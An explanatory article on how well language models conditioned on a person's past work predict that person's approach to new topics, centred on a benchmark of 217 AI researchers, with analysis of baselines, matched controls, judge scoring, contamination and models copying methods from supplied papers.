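# How well language models conditioned on a person's past work carry over to new topics

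## What it means to condition a model on a person's past work

A persona-conditioned model is a language model that receives information about a particular person and then acts, writes or chooses as that person would. The information usually comes from the person's history, which is a record of what they have done, such as papers, product reviews, messages, purchases and survey answers. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) express this as a formula in *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models*. For a request q from user u, the target is the response y that maximises P(y | q, C_u), where C_u is the data the system holds on that user. Much of the research aims to serve users rather than impersonate them, but the usual test for both purposes is to hide something the person wrote or chose and measure how close the model's output comes to it.

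People mostly want such models for questions the history does not answer. A simulated expert is of little use on problems the expert has already solved in print. Survey stand-ins, models that answer in place of a respondent, are useful mainly for questions the respondent was never asked. A personal assistant that has processed a year of work email will eventually be asked about a family holiday. Such memory is now common, and *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the commercial systems that keep information about a user across sessions. In each case the model has to use history from one domain to answer questions in another, where a domain is an area such as a research topic, a product category or a part of daily life. In *MemoryCD*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models and six memory methods on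 years of real Amazon reviews from 12 domains and concluded that existing methods fall far short of satisfying users.

### A researcher who changes subject

*Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict how 217 AI researchers would approach a new topic. One case from the paper will serve as a running example.

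The researcher worked on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. An early paper, *ConjNLI*, dealt with sentences containing "and", "or" and "but". If a man is a Worcester resident and a member of the Democratic Party, it follows that he is a member of the party. But if five men and women are sitting, it does not follow that five men are sitting, and models at the time often failed to distinguish such cases. The paper's remedies included synthetic training data, adversarial fine-tuning and extra information about the grammatical roles of words. The same researcher later studied whether one language model can teach a weaker one by explaining answers to it when it may explain only a fraction of the problems. In the proposed solution, the teacher builds a rough model of the student and uses it to choose the problems where an explanation would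 help most.

The simulating model received two early papers, *ConjNLI* and one on automatically grading students' short answers, along with the background paragraph of the teaching paper. It had to use these to write the teaching paper's approach and solution. Some ideas from *ConjNLI* could plausibly carry over, such as the suspicion that models reach right answers by shallow shortcuts, but its use of adversarial fine-tuning and grammatical roles probably should not.

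### Three ways to supply the history

Most deployed systems condition the model through the prompt, according to *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), and the simplest version pastes in the records themselves. A retriever (a search program) scores each record by how closely its words or meaning match the current request, and the few that score highest go into the prompt before the request. The model's weights do not change, so the system can use a new record as soon as it exists. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early benchmark for this method, which has seven tasks and is still widely used.

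Retrieval helps only if the person's past work contains something relevant. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) identifies domains with sparse user data as a weakness, and a change of subject is the extreme case, because a retriever set to return two papers will return two however distant they are. The grading paper at least concerns education, but *ConjNLI* has very little to do with teaching. Retrieving more records does not fix this and can make the output worse. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of retrieved records on six LaMP tasks. Quality was best at five records and lower at ten, while the share of cases in which using the history gave worse output than using none rose from 23.2% to 31.7%.

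A language model can read a person's history and write a short profile of their interests, habits and style, which goes into the prompt in place of the records. *STEP-BACK PROFILING* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this for LaMP users and for teams of scientists. With these profiles, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, predicted product ratings with an average error of 0.27 stars, compared with 0.66 with retrieved reviews and 0.70 with no history. On guessing which paper an author would cite, profiles were less accurate than retrieval, at 62% against 70%, perhaps because a summary drops details the task needs. Profiles are attractive for a change of subject because a trait such as "distrusts shallow shortcuts" applies to teaching as well as to grammar. But summaries can discard minority preferences and recent ones, as *Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out, and a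 recent preference may be the best clue to where someone is heading. Some systems, such as the one in *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (2023), use both a summary and raw records.

Fine-tuning stores a person's history in the model's weights by training on their records. Usually this training changes only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and leaves the original model fixed. Developers can train one adapter per person, or a single adapter on everybody's records with a label or profile identifying each person. A shared adapter has to fit people who differ, while a personal adapter is trained on very little data. For example, the researchers in the part of the benchmark that Gu and colleagues annotated by hand have about 19 papers each. Du and colleagues note that training on so few examples tends to fit incidental features.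 A model trained on our researcher's papers could, for instance, mainly learn to write about conjunctions.

### Four kinds of shift

A person's past work is a sample of situations, covering certain subjects, a certain period and certain kinds of output. A new task is in-distribution for that person if it could plausibly have come from the same mix, and out-of-distribution otherwise. For our researcher, another paper on conjunctions would be in-distribution, but the teaching paper is not. The distinction is a matter of degree, and a task can be out-of-distribution in four ways.

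Some evaluations test a system on different people from those it was tuned on, as in the user split of LaMP. *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (2025), for example, trained on 100 users and tested on 50 others. The test users' own records still go into the prompt, so these evaluations check whether the method works for new people, but not how well one person's history carries over to new topics.

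The new task can come from a later time than the past work, as in LaMP's time split, which uses people's early records to predict their later behaviour. Tastes and goals change in the meantime, sometimes within days or hours, according to Du and colleagues.

The domain can be new, as with the move from inference to teaching. This shift matters most for simulated experts, and it is the one that LaMP's splits don't control, because someone who reviewed kitchen goods two years ago may well still be reviewing them now.

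The format can also be new. The same user may want different things from a short reply, a long text and a structured command to another program. A researcher who writes cautious introductions may write blunt peer reviews.

In real data, these seldom change one at a time. In the benchmark of Gu and colleagues, the papers on the new topic are also more recent than the history, most often by about two years. *MUSES* (Pandey, Kwon and Yu, 2026), a benchmark for predicting the literature behind a researcher's next paper, splits its training and test data by both person and date. When several things change together, the change of topic is only one possible cause of a drop in score.

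### Why one score means little

Suppose a model with the researcher's old papers in its prompt scores 3.1 out of 5 on the teaching task. Its training may have covered language models well enough for it to propose a decent plan without the papers. The papers may have helped only as examples of what an approach and a solution look like, which anyone's papers would have done. Or they may have provided information about this particular researcher. Distinguishing these explanations requires two baselines, a run with no history and a run with another person's history.

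Comparing a person's own history only with other people's work, or only with no history, can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 3.22 for similarity to the real papers when Gu and colleagues gave it no history, 3.13 when they gave it the researchers' own earlier work, and 2.94 when they gave it work by randomly chosen authors. Both kinds of history lowered the score, but a comparison between just those two would suggest that the researchers' own work had helped. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu and colleagues guard against this mistake by counting a history as personally useful only if it also beats an empty prompt.

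The choice of the other person also matters, because a random author differs from our researcher in subject and period as well as in way of thinking. A matched control is a run that uses someone else's history with similar topics, dates and length. For each record, Liu and colleagues looked for three records by other users that matched it on task, content, relevance to the request, length and, where available, date. They did not match on how the user had responded, because that was what they were testing.

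| Run | What the model receives besides the new task, in the running example |
|---|---|
| No history | Nothing |
| Random other person | Papers by some other AI researcher on any subject |
| Matched control | Another researcher's papers on the same subjects as the history, from the same years and of similar length |
| Own distant-domain history | *ConjNLI* and the grading paper |
| Own in-domain history | The researcher's other recent papers on the new topic |

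The person signal is the score with a person's own history minus the score with the matched control. The topic signal is the gain from history about the right topic, whoever produced it; the matched control minus the random other person gives an estimate. What remains is the benefit of having any example to look at. The three add up to the whole gain:

own − none = (own − matched) + (matched − random) + (random − none)

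*Less Is Personal* measures the log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) that a fixed model gives to the person's real answer. Compared with no history, the person's own records raised it by 0.041, matched records from other users by 0.024, and random users' records by 0.012. These differences attribute 0.017 of the gain to the person, 0.012 to the topic and 0.012 to having any examples at all. More than half of the apparent gain from personalization would therefore have come from other people's records. The proportions vary a good deal with the task. When Pandey and colleagues ranked candidate papers for a researcher's next project, ranking quality was 6.3 to 6.9 times as high with the researcher's own history as with matched histories. Neither result isolates the effect of a change of subject.

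The transfer gap is the score with in-domain history minus the score with distant-domain history. A gap can come from the change of topic even when the model captures the person equally well in both domains. Suppose our researcher's recent papers on teaching yield a score of 3.7 and the old papers on inference yield 3.3, a gap of 0.4. If matched papers by other people yield 3.5 on teaching and 3.1 on inference, the person signal, which is the researcher's score minus the matched score, is 0.2 in both domains, and the whole gap comes from topic. In general, the transfer gap equals the loss of person signal plus the loss that matched controls also show, and only a study with matched controls in both domains can separate the two. Gu and colleagues compared in-domain with distant histories but drew their other-person histories at random, so their data can't be used to separate these losses.

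### The measures

Four kinds of score recur in the experiments. ROUGE measures word overlap by counting the words, word pairs or longer sequences that a model's text shares with what the person wrote. It is easy to compute, but a text with the right vocabulary can score well even if its idea is wrong.

A language model can also act as a judge and grade the text against a rubric. In Gu and colleagues' rubric for similarity to the real paper, a 5 means the technical essence is identical, a 3 means the proposal has the right problem but a different method, and a 1 means it is unrelated. The judge's score and word overlap can move in opposite directions. In the Llama runs above, the researchers' own papers raised the single-word overlap score from 22.1 to 24.1, while the judge's score fell from 3.22 to 3.13.

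When the answer is a number, such as a star rating, the usual measure is mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted number and the real one. If a model predicts four stars for one item and three for another, and the person gave them five and three, the error is 0.5.

Hit@K is the share of ranked lists that have at least one correct item among the first K. A Hit@100 of 30% means that for three researchers in ten, the top 100 suggestions include at least one paper they later cited. A system can therefore score well while missing most of what a researcher went on to cite.

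## Predicting how a researcher will approach a new topic

*DeepConnect* (2026) presents a tool for finding collaborators in other fields that lets a user rehearse a first conversation with a simulated version of a candidate before writing to the real one. The tool gives GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, the candidate's name, fields and abstracts, and instructs it to keep to those publications and to say when a topic falls outside them. These instructions are sensible for a rehearsal, but they leave open how well the model could predict the candidate's approach to an unfamiliar problem.

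*MirrorMind* (2025) came a little closer to testing new topics. Its benchmark covers 200 authors from many sciences. In half the questions, a model sees an author's recent papers and must pick which of ten candidates the author wrote next. Most people's next paper resembles their last few, so matching topics may often be enough to find it. In a benchmark published in March 2026, Gu and colleagues tried to prevent this by testing models on a topic missing from each researcher's history.

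### Building the benchmark

The benchmark has 3,422 first-author papers by 217 AI researchers. Ten senior PhD students prepared the papers of 100 researchers by hand, and a language model prepared the rest. They copied four passages word for word from each introduction. The background describes the problem and earlier work, the motivation gives the reason for doing something new, the approach is the plan, and the solution is what the authors did. In the hand-prepared papers, the approach and solution together average 196 tokens, so a simulation has to match a paragraph or two rather than a whole paper.

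In the teaching paper from the running example, the background is that good teachers understand what their students don't know, and it ends with the point that nobody yet knows how well language models can teach. The motivation is that explaining takes a lot of work, so a teacher should pick the problems worth explaining and adapt the explanation to the student. The approach is the teacher's rough model of the student, and the solution consists of five research questions and the experiments that answered them.

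The annotators then sorted each researcher's papers into topic clusters by title and abstract, which gave an average of about 2.3 clusters per researcher. The cluster with the latest average date became the test, and the others supplied the history. Each cluster needed at least three papers, and papers that fit no cluster were excluded. The benchmark therefore covers lasting changes of subject and omits one-off excursions, which may well be harder to predict. The changes are also moderate, since everyone in the data works on AI and our researcher moved from one question about language to another.

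Gu and colleagues ran their simulation experiments on the hand-prepared papers, so the scores come from 100 researchers rather than 217. That was probably wise, because the automatically prepared data is less reliable. On 199 papers processed by both the students and the model, word-level agreement between the two (an F1 score, which penalises both omissions and additions) ranged from 0.73 for backgrounds to 0.57 for motivations. One human expert and two language models also checked the automatic clusters of 30 researchers, and all three accepted the clusters for only 21.

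Each test paper becomes a task like the one in the running example, with a background passage and two retrieved papers. The prompt describes the model as "a brilliant researcher" facing a new challenge and presents the two papers as "inspiration". It doesn't name the actual researcher or ask the model to work as that person would, so a model that treats the papers as optional reading, or borrows a technique from them, is arguably doing what the prompt asks. Only some later variants, which Gu and colleagues tried as improvements, told the model to embody the scholar.

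### Five versions of the same task

Gu and colleagues ran each task under five conditions, which differ in what the model receives besides the background:

- Nothing at all.
- Two papers by randomly chosen other researchers.
- Two of the researcher's own papers from the older clusters. This is the distant-domain history.
- Two of the researcher's own papers from the test cluster, leaving out the one to be predicted. This is the in-domain history.
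- The real motivation of the test paper, including its core idea.

The last condition is meant as an upper bound, since the motivation tells the model what the researcher found worth doing. The motivation also reveals much of the approach. In the teaching example, it already includes one model guiding another, choosing which problems to explain, and adapting explanations to the student. The model mainly has to predict the mechanism, in which the teacher estimates how the student would answer with and without its help.

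The "nothing" condition also gives the model some information, because the researcher wrote the background passage to lead up to their own solution. The passage in our example already mentions "theory of mind" (the ability to work out what someone else knows) and explanations tailored to the listener, both central to the paper's answer. A model can pick up these hints without any history, which leaves less for the history to add.

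### Similarity and five "cognitive" scores

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, graded each proposal's similarity to the real paper on the 1-to-5 rubric described earlier. Since the background passage states the problem, almost any competent answer should earn about a 3. A 4 also requires the right core idea, though the implementation may differ. Most of the differences between conditions therefore fall within a narrow band above 3, so a change of 0.2 is more substantial than it would be if scores were spread across the whole scale.

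A language-model judge also gave five scores, again from 1 to 5, that Gu and colleagues call cognitive. Premise covers how the researcher frames problems and what they assume. Strategy covers lasting preferences, such as choosing interpretable methods over slightly more accurate opaque ones. Logic covers how they argue from a difficulty to an innovation, and keywords covers their habitual vocabulary. The taboos score is high when a proposal avoids or criticises methods the researcher tends to reject.

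A language model first wrote a profile of the researcher on each of the five dimensions. It received the test paper's title and introduction and a list of the researcher's earlier papers, and had to identify what the new paper carried over from the earlier ones and pick five papers as evidence. The judge then compared the proposal with this profile, the chosen papers and the real solution.

Gu and colleagues also report word overlap, but it is of little use for comparing models. Without history, GPT-5.1 scored 9.5 for single-word overlap and Llama-3.1-8B scored 22.1, although the judges preferred GPT-5.1 on every other measure except BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words. GPT-5.1 probably scored lower because its proposals were longer. The only one printed in full has eight numbered sections, with loss functions and deployment advice, while the original is a few sentences long.

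*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence for trusting language-model judges over word-overlap measures. Its benchmark draws on 98,000 recent AI papers, and models have to write the title and abstract of a real later paper. When compared with 250 similarity rankings by experts, the overlap measure ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of 0.27 and BERTScore 0.40. The paper's own language-model judge scored between 0.53 and 0.57, and the experts' agreement with one another fell in the same range. However, that judge was a larger model with specially constructed examples, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5-nano is reliable.

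### Own history against other people's

The table shows results for the four models that Gu and colleagues feature. The first number in each cell is similarity to the real paper, and the second is the average of the five cognitive scores.

| What the model received | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 3.22 / 3.09 | 3.41 / 3.52 | 3.48 / 3.81 | 3.64 / 4.18 |
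| Random other authors | 2.94 / 2.88 | 3.19 / 3.36 | 3.27 / 3.63 | 3.49 / 4.10 |
| Own distant-domain history | 3.13 / 3.12 | 3.33 / 3.56 | 3.42 / 3.81 | 3.62 / 4.22 |
| Own in-domain history | 3.44 / 3.58 | 3.59 / 4.03 | 3.59 / 4.02 | 3.72 / 4.40 |
| Real motivation revealed | 3.63 / 3.71 | 3.83 / 4.17 | 3.86 / 4.17 | 3.99 / 4.50 |

Models given the researcher's own distant history score higher than models given random authors' work, by 0.13 to 0.19 on similarity and by 0.07 to 0.28 on the individual cognitive scores. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that models respond to whose history they are given, and call it behavioural simulation. But models given in-domain history score 0.33 higher on average on the cognitive scores than those given distant history. Gu and colleagues argue that if a model had extracted a researcher's way of thinking from the distant history, it could have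 applied that to the new topic, and the in-domain history should have added less. They conclude that models imitate what researchers have done without internalising how they think, and human raters mostly agreed.

The 0.33 gap is an average over the four models in the table. The gap is 0.47 for Qwen-3-8B but 0.18 for GPT-5.1. With the 15 additional models in the appendix, the average over all 19 is 0.37. In-domain history came out ahead of distant history every time.

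For the four featured models, the gap is widest on the premise dimension, at 0.42, and narrowest on keywords, at 0.25. We would expect the reverse if in-domain papers helped only by supplying the right vocabulary. But this doesn't show that the advantage is specific to the researcher, because people who work on the same topic also tend to share assumptions about it.

### Own history against none

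The earlier warning about leaving out the no-history run applies to all four models in the table, not just Llama-3.1-8B. Each came closer to the real paper when given no history than when given the researcher's own distant work.

The same holds across the appendix, where 18 of the 19 models scored lower with distant history than with no history, and GPT-3.5 tied at 3.38. The median loss was 0.08. The largest credible loss was 0.79, for Gemma-7B, an older small model from Google that apparently handled the extra text poorly. GLM-4.1V-9B has a larger reported loss, but its no-history score of 4.35 is almost certainly a misprint. That score is far above every other model's, and above the 3.82 that the same model scored when given the real motivation. The same block of the table also labels two different rows as the researcher's distant history, so it wasn't proofread carefully. Any plausible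 correction would still leave the model's no-history score above its distant-history score.

Random authors' papers lowered similarity in all 19 models, and the researcher's own papers lowered it less. On this measure, the advantage of own history over random history is therefore mostly a smaller loss of similarity from irrelevant papers. Gu and colleagues read the advantage as sensitivity to the individual, but it could arise because a person's old topic is usually closer to their new one than a random colleague's topic is.

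Part of the transfer gap comes from distant history lowering scores below the no-history baseline. For Llama-3.1-8B, similarity is 0.31 higher with in-domain history than with distant history. In-domain history raises similarity by 0.22 over the baseline, and distant history lowers it by 0.09. For the four featured models, this drop accounts for between a fifth and about a third of the similarity gap.

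The cognitive scores are more mixed. The table below counts how many of the 19 models scored higher with distant history than with no history, and how many scored lower.

| Score | Higher with distant history | Same | Lower with distant history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the real paper | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| Premise | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Strategy | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Logic | 12 | 0 | 7 |
| Keywords | 6 | 1 | 12 |
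| Taboos | 19 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the five rose in 14 models, fell in four and stayed level in one, but most of the changes were below 0.1. Taboos account for much of the rise. Without them, the average rose in 11 models and fell in eight, which is close to the even split expected by chance.

The taboo result is the best evidence in the data that something carries over from one topic to another. The taboo score rose in every model given the researcher's own papers, sometimes by 0.2 or 0.3, while random authors' papers lowered it in 15 of the 19. Plausibly, what researchers avoid is more stable than what they do. Someone who distrusts brute-force data fitting in one area may well distrust it in the next. A less interesting possibility is that any old papers from the same subfield, whoever wrote them, steer a model away from methods foreign to that subfield. Testing this would require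 papers by a colleague with the same interests, which no condition included.

The 18 out of 19 count is limited evidence, because the tables have no error bars and a difference as small as GPT-5.1's 0.02 may well be noise. The 19 results also aren't independent. All the models were tested on the same papers and scored by the same judge, so a quirk in either would push their scores in the same direction. The safe conclusion is that two old papers on another subject didn't help these models predict the content of the new paper, and probably made their predictions slightly worse.

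Similarity scores can also fall because a model's forecasts are more specific, which has little to do with the person. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, had models forecast the ideas that 52 AI research communities would publish in the following months. When the models worked from a summary of recent papers, at least one of five forecasts by the small Qwen2.5-7B matched a later paper in 95% of cases, against 76% for the much stronger GPT-4.1. A separate assessment, made without knowledge of the outcomes, found that the Qwen2.5 forecasts were broader. Broad ideas are easier to match, but Li and colleagues could not establish how much of the advantage came from breadth.

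Something similar may have happened in the researcher benchmark. Given only the background, a model may write a general plan that overlaps with many possible papers, including the real one. With *ConjNLI* in the prompt, it may propose particular methods, and its score drops if those are wrong. That prediction is then worse, but the no-history proposal's higher score doesn't come from having more information about the researcher.

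### Topic and date change together

The in-domain papers are also the more recent ones. They reflect the researcher's current methods and collaborators and the models popular that year, which would help predict another paper from the same period even if its subject were different. Separating topic from time would also require recent papers on a distant topic and old papers on the same topic. Gu and colleagues have neither, because their split puts the newest cluster in the test and the older ones in the history. We therefore can't tell from the scores how much of the 0.33 is due to topic and how much to time.

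Some of the in-domain papers may also be newer than the paper to be predicted. Gu and colleagues left out the test paper when they drew on the rest of its cluster, but they describe no filter on date. If our researcher wrote a follow-up to the teaching paper, its background section would very likely summarise the earlier result, including the teacher that simulates its student. A model given the follow-up could copy the answer from it, and this leak would make in-domain history look more useful than it is.

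The scores are consistent with some leakage but don't prove it. Revealing the real motivation raised the cognitive scores above those with no history, and in-domain history achieved 59% to 79% of that improvement. That is a lot for two papers that supposedly contain only ideas close to the answer. On similarity, the share was lower, from 23% for GPT-5.1 to 54% for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that in-domain papers conveyed the framing more often than the specific idea.

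Old test papers cause a different problem, because the model was not told to stay within the methods of the time. One printed example concerns a 2014 competition on detecting sentiment in tweets. The researcher's earlier work had used the web as a free source of training data, and GPT-5.1 extended that idea to social media in some detail, with a Transformer, a type of network that appeared only in 2017. The real paper described organising the competition and annotating a collection of tweets. Part of the difference between the prediction and the real paper therefore reflects methods developed after 2014.

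### No control for other people on the same topic

The benchmark's random authors work anywhere in AI, so it has no matched control for either distant or in-domain history. Two recent papers by another group on teaching with language models might have raised our researcher's scores as much as the researcher's own papers.

The same gap appears in a later study. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, had a model propose one research direction for each of 24 researchers, based on their biographies and publication titles. A direction's rated fit was 0.765 for the intended researcher and 0.594 on average for the others. But the researchers were split equally among three areas of AI, so 16 of the 23 others worked in a different area from the intended researcher, and the difference in topic alone would produce a poor fit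 with them. Within an area, the model sometimes failed to distinguish between researchers. Two pairs received nearly identical ideas, all about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis.

Studies that control for topic find a smaller personal component, at least for research ideas. Ajith and colleagues gave GPT-5 the papers that a real paper had built on most heavily, and its attempt at the title and abstract scored 5.64 on a scale from 1 to 10. Adding earlier papers by the same authors raised the score to 5.72, while adding other related papers lowered it to 5.59. The related papers are a rough control for topic, so the difference of 0.13 suggests that authors' own papers contain a little information beyond their subject. This comparison doesn't test transfer to new topics, because the authors' earlier papers could be on near or distant topics. GPT-5 also already had the key references,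 which greatly narrow down a paper's content.

Gu, Lin and colleagues ran the cleanest control in *TIGER* (November 2026). They asked two PhD researchers to rate the same 2,000 AI-generated ideas, which answered 400 research requests. For each researcher, they trained a model on the ratings for 320 requests and tested how often it predicted which of two ideas that person preferred on the other 80. For the first researcher's preferences, the model trained on their own ratings was right on 76.6% of pairs, and the model trained on the other researcher's ratings was right on 74.7%. For the second researcher's preferences, the figures were 80.0% and 74.6%.

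Both people rated the same ideas, so topic, date and length cannot explain the differences. The person signal is 1.9 points for one and 5.3 for the other. Most of what the models learned was common to both researchers. The new requests came from the same mix as the old ones, so the experiment did not test a change of subject, and it used ratings rather than past papers. Two people are also a very small sample. Pandey and colleagues found a much larger personal part in a different task, predicting reading.

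Even with a well-matched control, it would be unclear whose approach a paper reflects. Papers in the *PreScience* collection have about five authors on average. Restricting the benchmark to first-author papers helps, since the first author usually did most of the work. But first authors are often students, and they may change supervisor or employer at the same time as they change topic. A failure to transfer from *ConjNLI* to the teaching paper could partly reflect a real difference between the two teams.

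### Papers the models may have read

The annotators worked through each researcher's papers from the most cited down, so the benchmark favors influential work, which is also the work most likely to be in models' training data. The teaching paper appeared in 2023, before the September 2024 cutoff that *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark on detecting invented citations, gives for GPT-5.1's training data. Restricting what goes into the prompt does not ensure that the answer is new to the model, as Li and colleagues point out about their own forecasts, because the answer may already be in its training data.

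Contamination would affect the five conditions unequally. A model that has partly memorized the teaching paper can do well from the background passage alone, and two papers on other subjects can then only interfere with its recall. This interference could partly explain why distant history scores below no history. In-domain papers might instead improve recall.

It is hard to tell how strong this is. *HALLMARK* shows that models recognise papers from their training data, but inconsistently. On real papers too recent for GPT-5.1 but within the training period of the later GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 28% as invented, a rate 28 percentage points lower than GPT-5.1's. Ajith and colleagues found that a model's scores hardly depended on whether its training data overlapped with the test period. That is reassuring for ordinary papers, but theirs average fewer than six citations in the first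 year, so the reassurance does not extend to the most-cited papers of 100 researchers.

### A profile built around the answer

The cognitive scores are supposed to measure how a researcher thinks across subjects, but the profile behind them starts from the test paper. A language model reads that paper's introduction first and then looks for precedents in the earlier work, so the profile will probably omit traits that appear only in the old papers. A proposal that resembles the test paper will match the profile well, whether the resemblance comes from a grasp of the researcher's thinking or just from being on the right topic. The judge also sees the real solution. Both of these favour in-domain history.

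The evaluation is also biased towards distant history, because the five papers that serve as evidence come from the same older clusters as the two papers in the prompt. If the model borrows a phrase or a preference from *ConjNLI*, and *ConjNLI* is also among the judge's evidence, the judge can credit the borrowing as a sign of the researcher's identity. That may be why distant history slightly raised several cognitive scores while it lowered similarity to what the researcher wrote.

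The scores from runs with no history are the clearest reason for caution about the cognitive scores. Under the rubric, a proposal that any researcher in the field could have written should get a 3, and a 4 requires capturing the core of this particular person's thinking. GPT-5.1 averaged 4.18 with no history and 4.10 with the papers of random strangers. In those runs, it could have known about the researcher only from the background passage or its training data. The judge more likely gave high marks to competent work on the right problem, in which case much of each cognitive score is not about the person. Differences between conditions can still be informative, but the absolute scores shouldn't be read as degrees of resemblance to a human mind.

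### No test yet on newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark on models from late 2026. The strongest models Gu and colleagues tested date from 2025, and the field has advanced a lot since then. The *TIGER* experiment is the closest recent work on individual researchers, but it doesn't repeat the test.

Extrapolating from the older results is risky because the evidence is mixed on whether the problem fades as models improve. GPT-5.1 had the smallest gap between in-domain and distant history and almost the smallest loss from distant history. But Grok-4, which did better than Gemini 2.5 without any history, had a larger cognitive gap (0.35 against 0.21). GPT-5.1 also had the least room to improve. Even the real motivation raised its cognitive average by only 0.32, compared with 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B, so its small gap may be due as much to scores already near the top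 of the scale as to any skill at applying a person's habits to a new subject.

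## Why models copy methods or ignore the history

The scores so far come from a language-model judge and don't show how a weak simulation goes wrong. Gu and colleagues also had three senior PhD students sort simulated proposals into four categories. The students rated 100 papers per condition, one from each researcher, for GPT-5.1 and Qwen-3-235B, a much larger relative of the 8B model in the earlier table.

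| Category | Qwen-3-235B, distant history | Qwen-3-235B, in-domain history | GPT-5.1, distant history | GPT-5.1, in-domain history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relation to the researcher's thinking | 11% | 3% | 9% | 3% |
| Simple imitation of earlier research | 58% | 35% | 51% | 26% |
| Attempted to follow the researcher's thinking but failed | 31% | 60% | 38% | 67% |
| Successful transfer of a way of thinking | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% |

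With distant history, most proposals either imitated the old papers or had no relation to the researcher. In-domain history cut the combined share of these two categories by 31 percentage points for both models, but the "attempted but failed" category grew by 29 points. Successful transfer rose by only one or two proposals in a hundred, which could easily be chance.

The raters agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). This is understandable, because they had to judge whether a text "attempted" to follow someone's thinking. Copying is also easier to spot across topics. A technique from *ConjNLI* stands out more in a proposal about teaching than a technique from another teaching paper would, so the raters may have missed some imitation in the in-domain condition. They also didn't rate the researchers' real passages, so we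 don't know how often a genuine change of subject would pass as successful transfer, and a rate of 4% would look less bad if the real papers reached only 40%.

The ratings cover two failures that may have different causes. A model copies when it reuses a specific method or detail from the history where the person would not have used it. It ignores the history when it answers as if it had none, or only a generic one.

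### What one proposal took from the old papers

Gu and colleagues print Qwen-3's proposal for the teaching paper in the running example. They call the 8B model "Qwen-3", so this is probably not one of the rated texts. Much of the proposal comes straight from the two old papers in the prompt.

| Element of the proposal | Source |
|---|---|
| A reasoning framework built on the *ConjNLI* data, to handle conjunctions, negations and quantifiers | *ConjNLI* |
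| Predicate-aware embeddings, which are vectors that carry information about grammatical roles | *ConjNLI* |
| An iterative adversarial fine-tuning algorithm | *ConjNLI* |
| Part-of-speech and partial-similarity features, combined with sentence vectors from an older system called InferSent | Grading paper |
| Handling of partial answers in tutoring dialogues | Grading paper |
| A claim that an industry dataset has demonstrated the method's scalability | Grading paper, which tested its own grading method on such a dataset |

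The terms borrowed in the proposal have mostly lost their function. *ConjNLI* used adversarial fine-tuning to target specific errors with "and" and "or". In the proposal, the same method is meant to bring explanations closer to human understanding, but nothing plays the adversary. The explanation in the proposal's worked example also adds nothing to the student's answer. The student says a car didn't start because it had too little fuel, and the AI teacher explains that it didn't start because it lacked sufficient fuel.

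The proposal omits the real paper's central idea, a teacher that estimates how much each explanation would help a particular student, and the limit on how many problems the teacher may explain. It does include explanations tailored to gaps in the recipient's knowledge, but that idea was already in the background passage.

Qwen-3 barely used the researcher's history in the reasoning it wrote before its answer. It wrote that conjunctions are difficult, then planned to break problems into steps and explain each one, a plan that doesn't require this researcher's papers. The adversarial training, embeddings and grading features appear only in the answer, as additions to that generic plan. The proposal therefore both copies methods and ignores the history, although a rater would have to choose a single category for it.

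The printed GPT-5.1 case, on sentiment in tweets, is subtler. The model predicted that the researcher would use hashtags and emoji as free training data, much as their earlier work had used the web. This was an analogy to the earlier work rather than a copy of its method, and a sensible researcher might have pursued it, but it was a poor prediction of what this researcher did. More capable models may copy ideas where weaker ones copy techniques, but two printed cases are too few to establish that.

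### Copying from papers when there is nobody to imitate

The best large-scale evidence on copying from supplied papers comes from a task without a persona. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, gave models a machine-learning topic and eight recent papers and asked for a research idea. To find out which papers an idea depended on, they removed one paper at a time, kept the text of the idea fixed, and measured how much the model's predictions for that text changed:

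influence of paper k = average over tokens j of JS(π_j, π_j without paper k)

π_j is the model's probability distribution for token j given everything before it. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and becomes larger the more they differ.

Wang and colleagues studied 45,000 ideas across 15 topics and traced the sources of ideas in five of those topics. They divided each idea into motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan, and found the most influential paper for each part. In 39.5% of ideas, the same paper was the most influential for all four parts, and in 79.3%, one or two papers were. Even after the researchers shuffled the papers, the one shown first received between 21.7% and 34.5% of the total influence, depending on the model, compared with 12.5% under an equal split. A paper's relevance to the topic had no clear independent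 effect.

This fits the teaching case, where *ConjNLI* came first in the prompt and contributed most to the proposal, although the grading paper was closer to the new subject. Swapping the two papers would be an easy way to check whether order was the reason. The influence measure is limited because it registers changes in wording as well as changes in ideas. Relying on a supplied paper is a mistake when the task is to predict the work of someone who has since changed topics, though not when the task is to build on the literature.

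### Testing the proposed causes

Gu and colleagues describe the models' behaviour with distant history as "lazy", because the models copy techniques from old papers or disregard the papers instead of extracting a way of thinking from them, which is harder. They also suggest two deeper causes, which they don't test. The first is that training to predict the next token averages over many authors and smooths out individual ways of thinking. The second is that training on human preferences then rewards answers that look good, whether or not they come from the right kind of reasoning. Other experiments are relevant to both suggestions.

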